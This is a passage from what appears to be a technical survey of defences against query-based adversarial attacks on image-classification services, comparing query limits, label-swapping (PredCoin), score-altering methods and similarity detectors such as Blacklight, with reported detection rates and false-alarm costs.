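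DPAttack's lead of 25 to 33 points on these services is much closer to its early lead on undefended models than to its small lead on adversarially trained ones. One possible explanation is that the services do not use adversarial training, but a few dozen queries are too few to establish that.

### Limiting queries and altering answers

A service can limit the number of queries, which hurts slow attacks most. On ResNet-50, cutting the budget from 1,000 queries to 50 lowers ADBA's success rate from 93.5 to 22.5 per cent, but DPAttack's only from 97.5 to 55 per cent. To stop DPAttack on most images, the limit would have to be below 50 queries, which could also affect ordinary customers unless the service applied it only to similar images.

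Altering some of the answers makes each query less informative. *PredCoin* (Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2021) proposes such a defence against hard-label attacks. A small second network uses the model's scores for each input to predict whether the input is a probe for estimating a gradient. If so, half the time the service returns the second most likely label instead of the most likely one.

Near a decision boundary, the two most likely labels are usually the correct one and a wrong one, so swapping them reverses the result of a sign test. If they are swapped half the time, the correct and reversed results cancel out on average. If the second network recognises 97 per cent of Sign-OPT's probes, only 3 per cent of the tests carry information, and the gradient estimate's typical cosine with the true gradient falls to 3 per cent of its usual value. Because the cosine grows with the square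 root of the number of tests, an attacker would need about 1,100 times as many to get the same accuracy, which is far more than a better update rule could save.

The defence can give ordinary users wrong labels, because the second network sometimes mistakes their images for probes. At 97 per cent accuracy, that network flags up to 3 per cent of ordinary inputs and half of those get the second label, so the model loses at most 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. Guo and colleagues report that PredCoin made models much more robust to the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and an evolutionary attack, even with 50,000 queries. They did not test it against RayS or its successors, which compare directions without estimating a gradient. Wrong labels could distort those comparisons too. They have less effect on a starting direction computed on a surrogate, because the attacker finds it without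 querying the target.

More recent defences against score-based attacks change the scores instead. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) replaces the margin between classes, which such attacks try to reduce, with a higher or lower value, depending on whether the true margin falls inside a pattern of small, evenly spaced intervals. A randomised version makes the method easier to analyse, but according to the paper it is vulnerable to an attacker who knows about the defence. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) also proposes a defence against these attacks. Neither approach affects a hard-label attack unless it also changes the top label.

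### Looking for similar queries

A third type of defence looks for the near-identical images that an attack sends. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reduces each image to a fingerprint of 50 hashes, which are short codes computed from small stretches of its pixels. Two images that differ only slightly share most of their hashes. If a new image shares at least half of its hashes with any earlier one, Blacklight treats it as part of an attack. It compares images from all accounts, so dividing the queries among several accounts does not evade it.

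On ImageNet, Blacklight detected four of five attacks after an average of 2 to 7 queries and the Boundary Attack after 48. When it also rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

To test whether more efficient attacks would escape detection, Li and colleagues took the query sequences of existing attacks and kept only an evenly spaced sample of each. The table shows how often Blacklight detected the shortened sequences. ECO is a score-based attack that does not estimate gradients.

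| Attack | 500 queries | 100 queries | 50 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, scores | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| NES, labels only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 90% | 89% | 48% |
| ECO | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |

Reducing an attack from thousands of queries to 50 hardly helps against Blacklight, since two similar images can be enough to trigger detection. Better gradient estimates do not reliably prevent detection either. Li and colleagues simulated black-box attacks with perfect gradient estimates, which no optimiser could improve on. Blacklight detected every attack modelled on a white-box method that took about six queries, and 81 per cent of those modelled on PGD, which took only about three.

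Saving queries mattered more against an earlier detector, Stateful Detection, which took about 52 queries to raise its first alarm on CIFAR-10. An attack that usually ends within 40 queries would often finish before that alarm.

A very good starting point can still help against Blacklight if the attack finishes very quickly. Liu and colleagues tested this on a vision transformer with a budget of 100 queries. Blacklight detected every ADBA attack, after two queries on average, and none succeeded. It detected 76.5 to 78 per cent of ordinary DPAttack runs, and 22 to 24.5 per cent succeeded, taking a mean of 11 to 17 queries. Without Blacklight, DPAttack had succeeded for 44.5 per cent of images on a vision transformer at the same budget, so the defence stopped about half of the attacks that would have worked.

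False alarms are harder to assess. Li and colleagues report that Blacklight wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of ordinary images, but they measured this on standard test sets, which contain mostly unrelated images. Guo and colleagues object that nobody has shown ordinary users do not send similar images. A security camera, for example, sends nearly the same image many times.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) addresses this with a second check. The system first looks for groups of similar images, then examines how the model's scores change from one image to the next. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores in an attack are related over time. Lee, Fang and Chang expect the scores for similar camera frames to vary independently.

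They report that the system detected every attack in their tests, with a false-positive rate of at most 6 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for an earlier detector. The attacks were the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, SimBA and Square Attack, which usually take dozens to thousands of queries. A pattern over time is harder to recognise in a short sequence, so these results may not apply to attacks that finish within 10 or 20 queries. Liu and colleagues report that attackers can evade similarity-based detection, as do Lee and colleagues.

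Even a 6 per cent false-positive rate could be too high for a busy service. If one in 1,000 query sequences is an attack, the detector would raise about 60 false alarms for each real attack. A service that blocked every flagged account would then mostly block ordinary customers.
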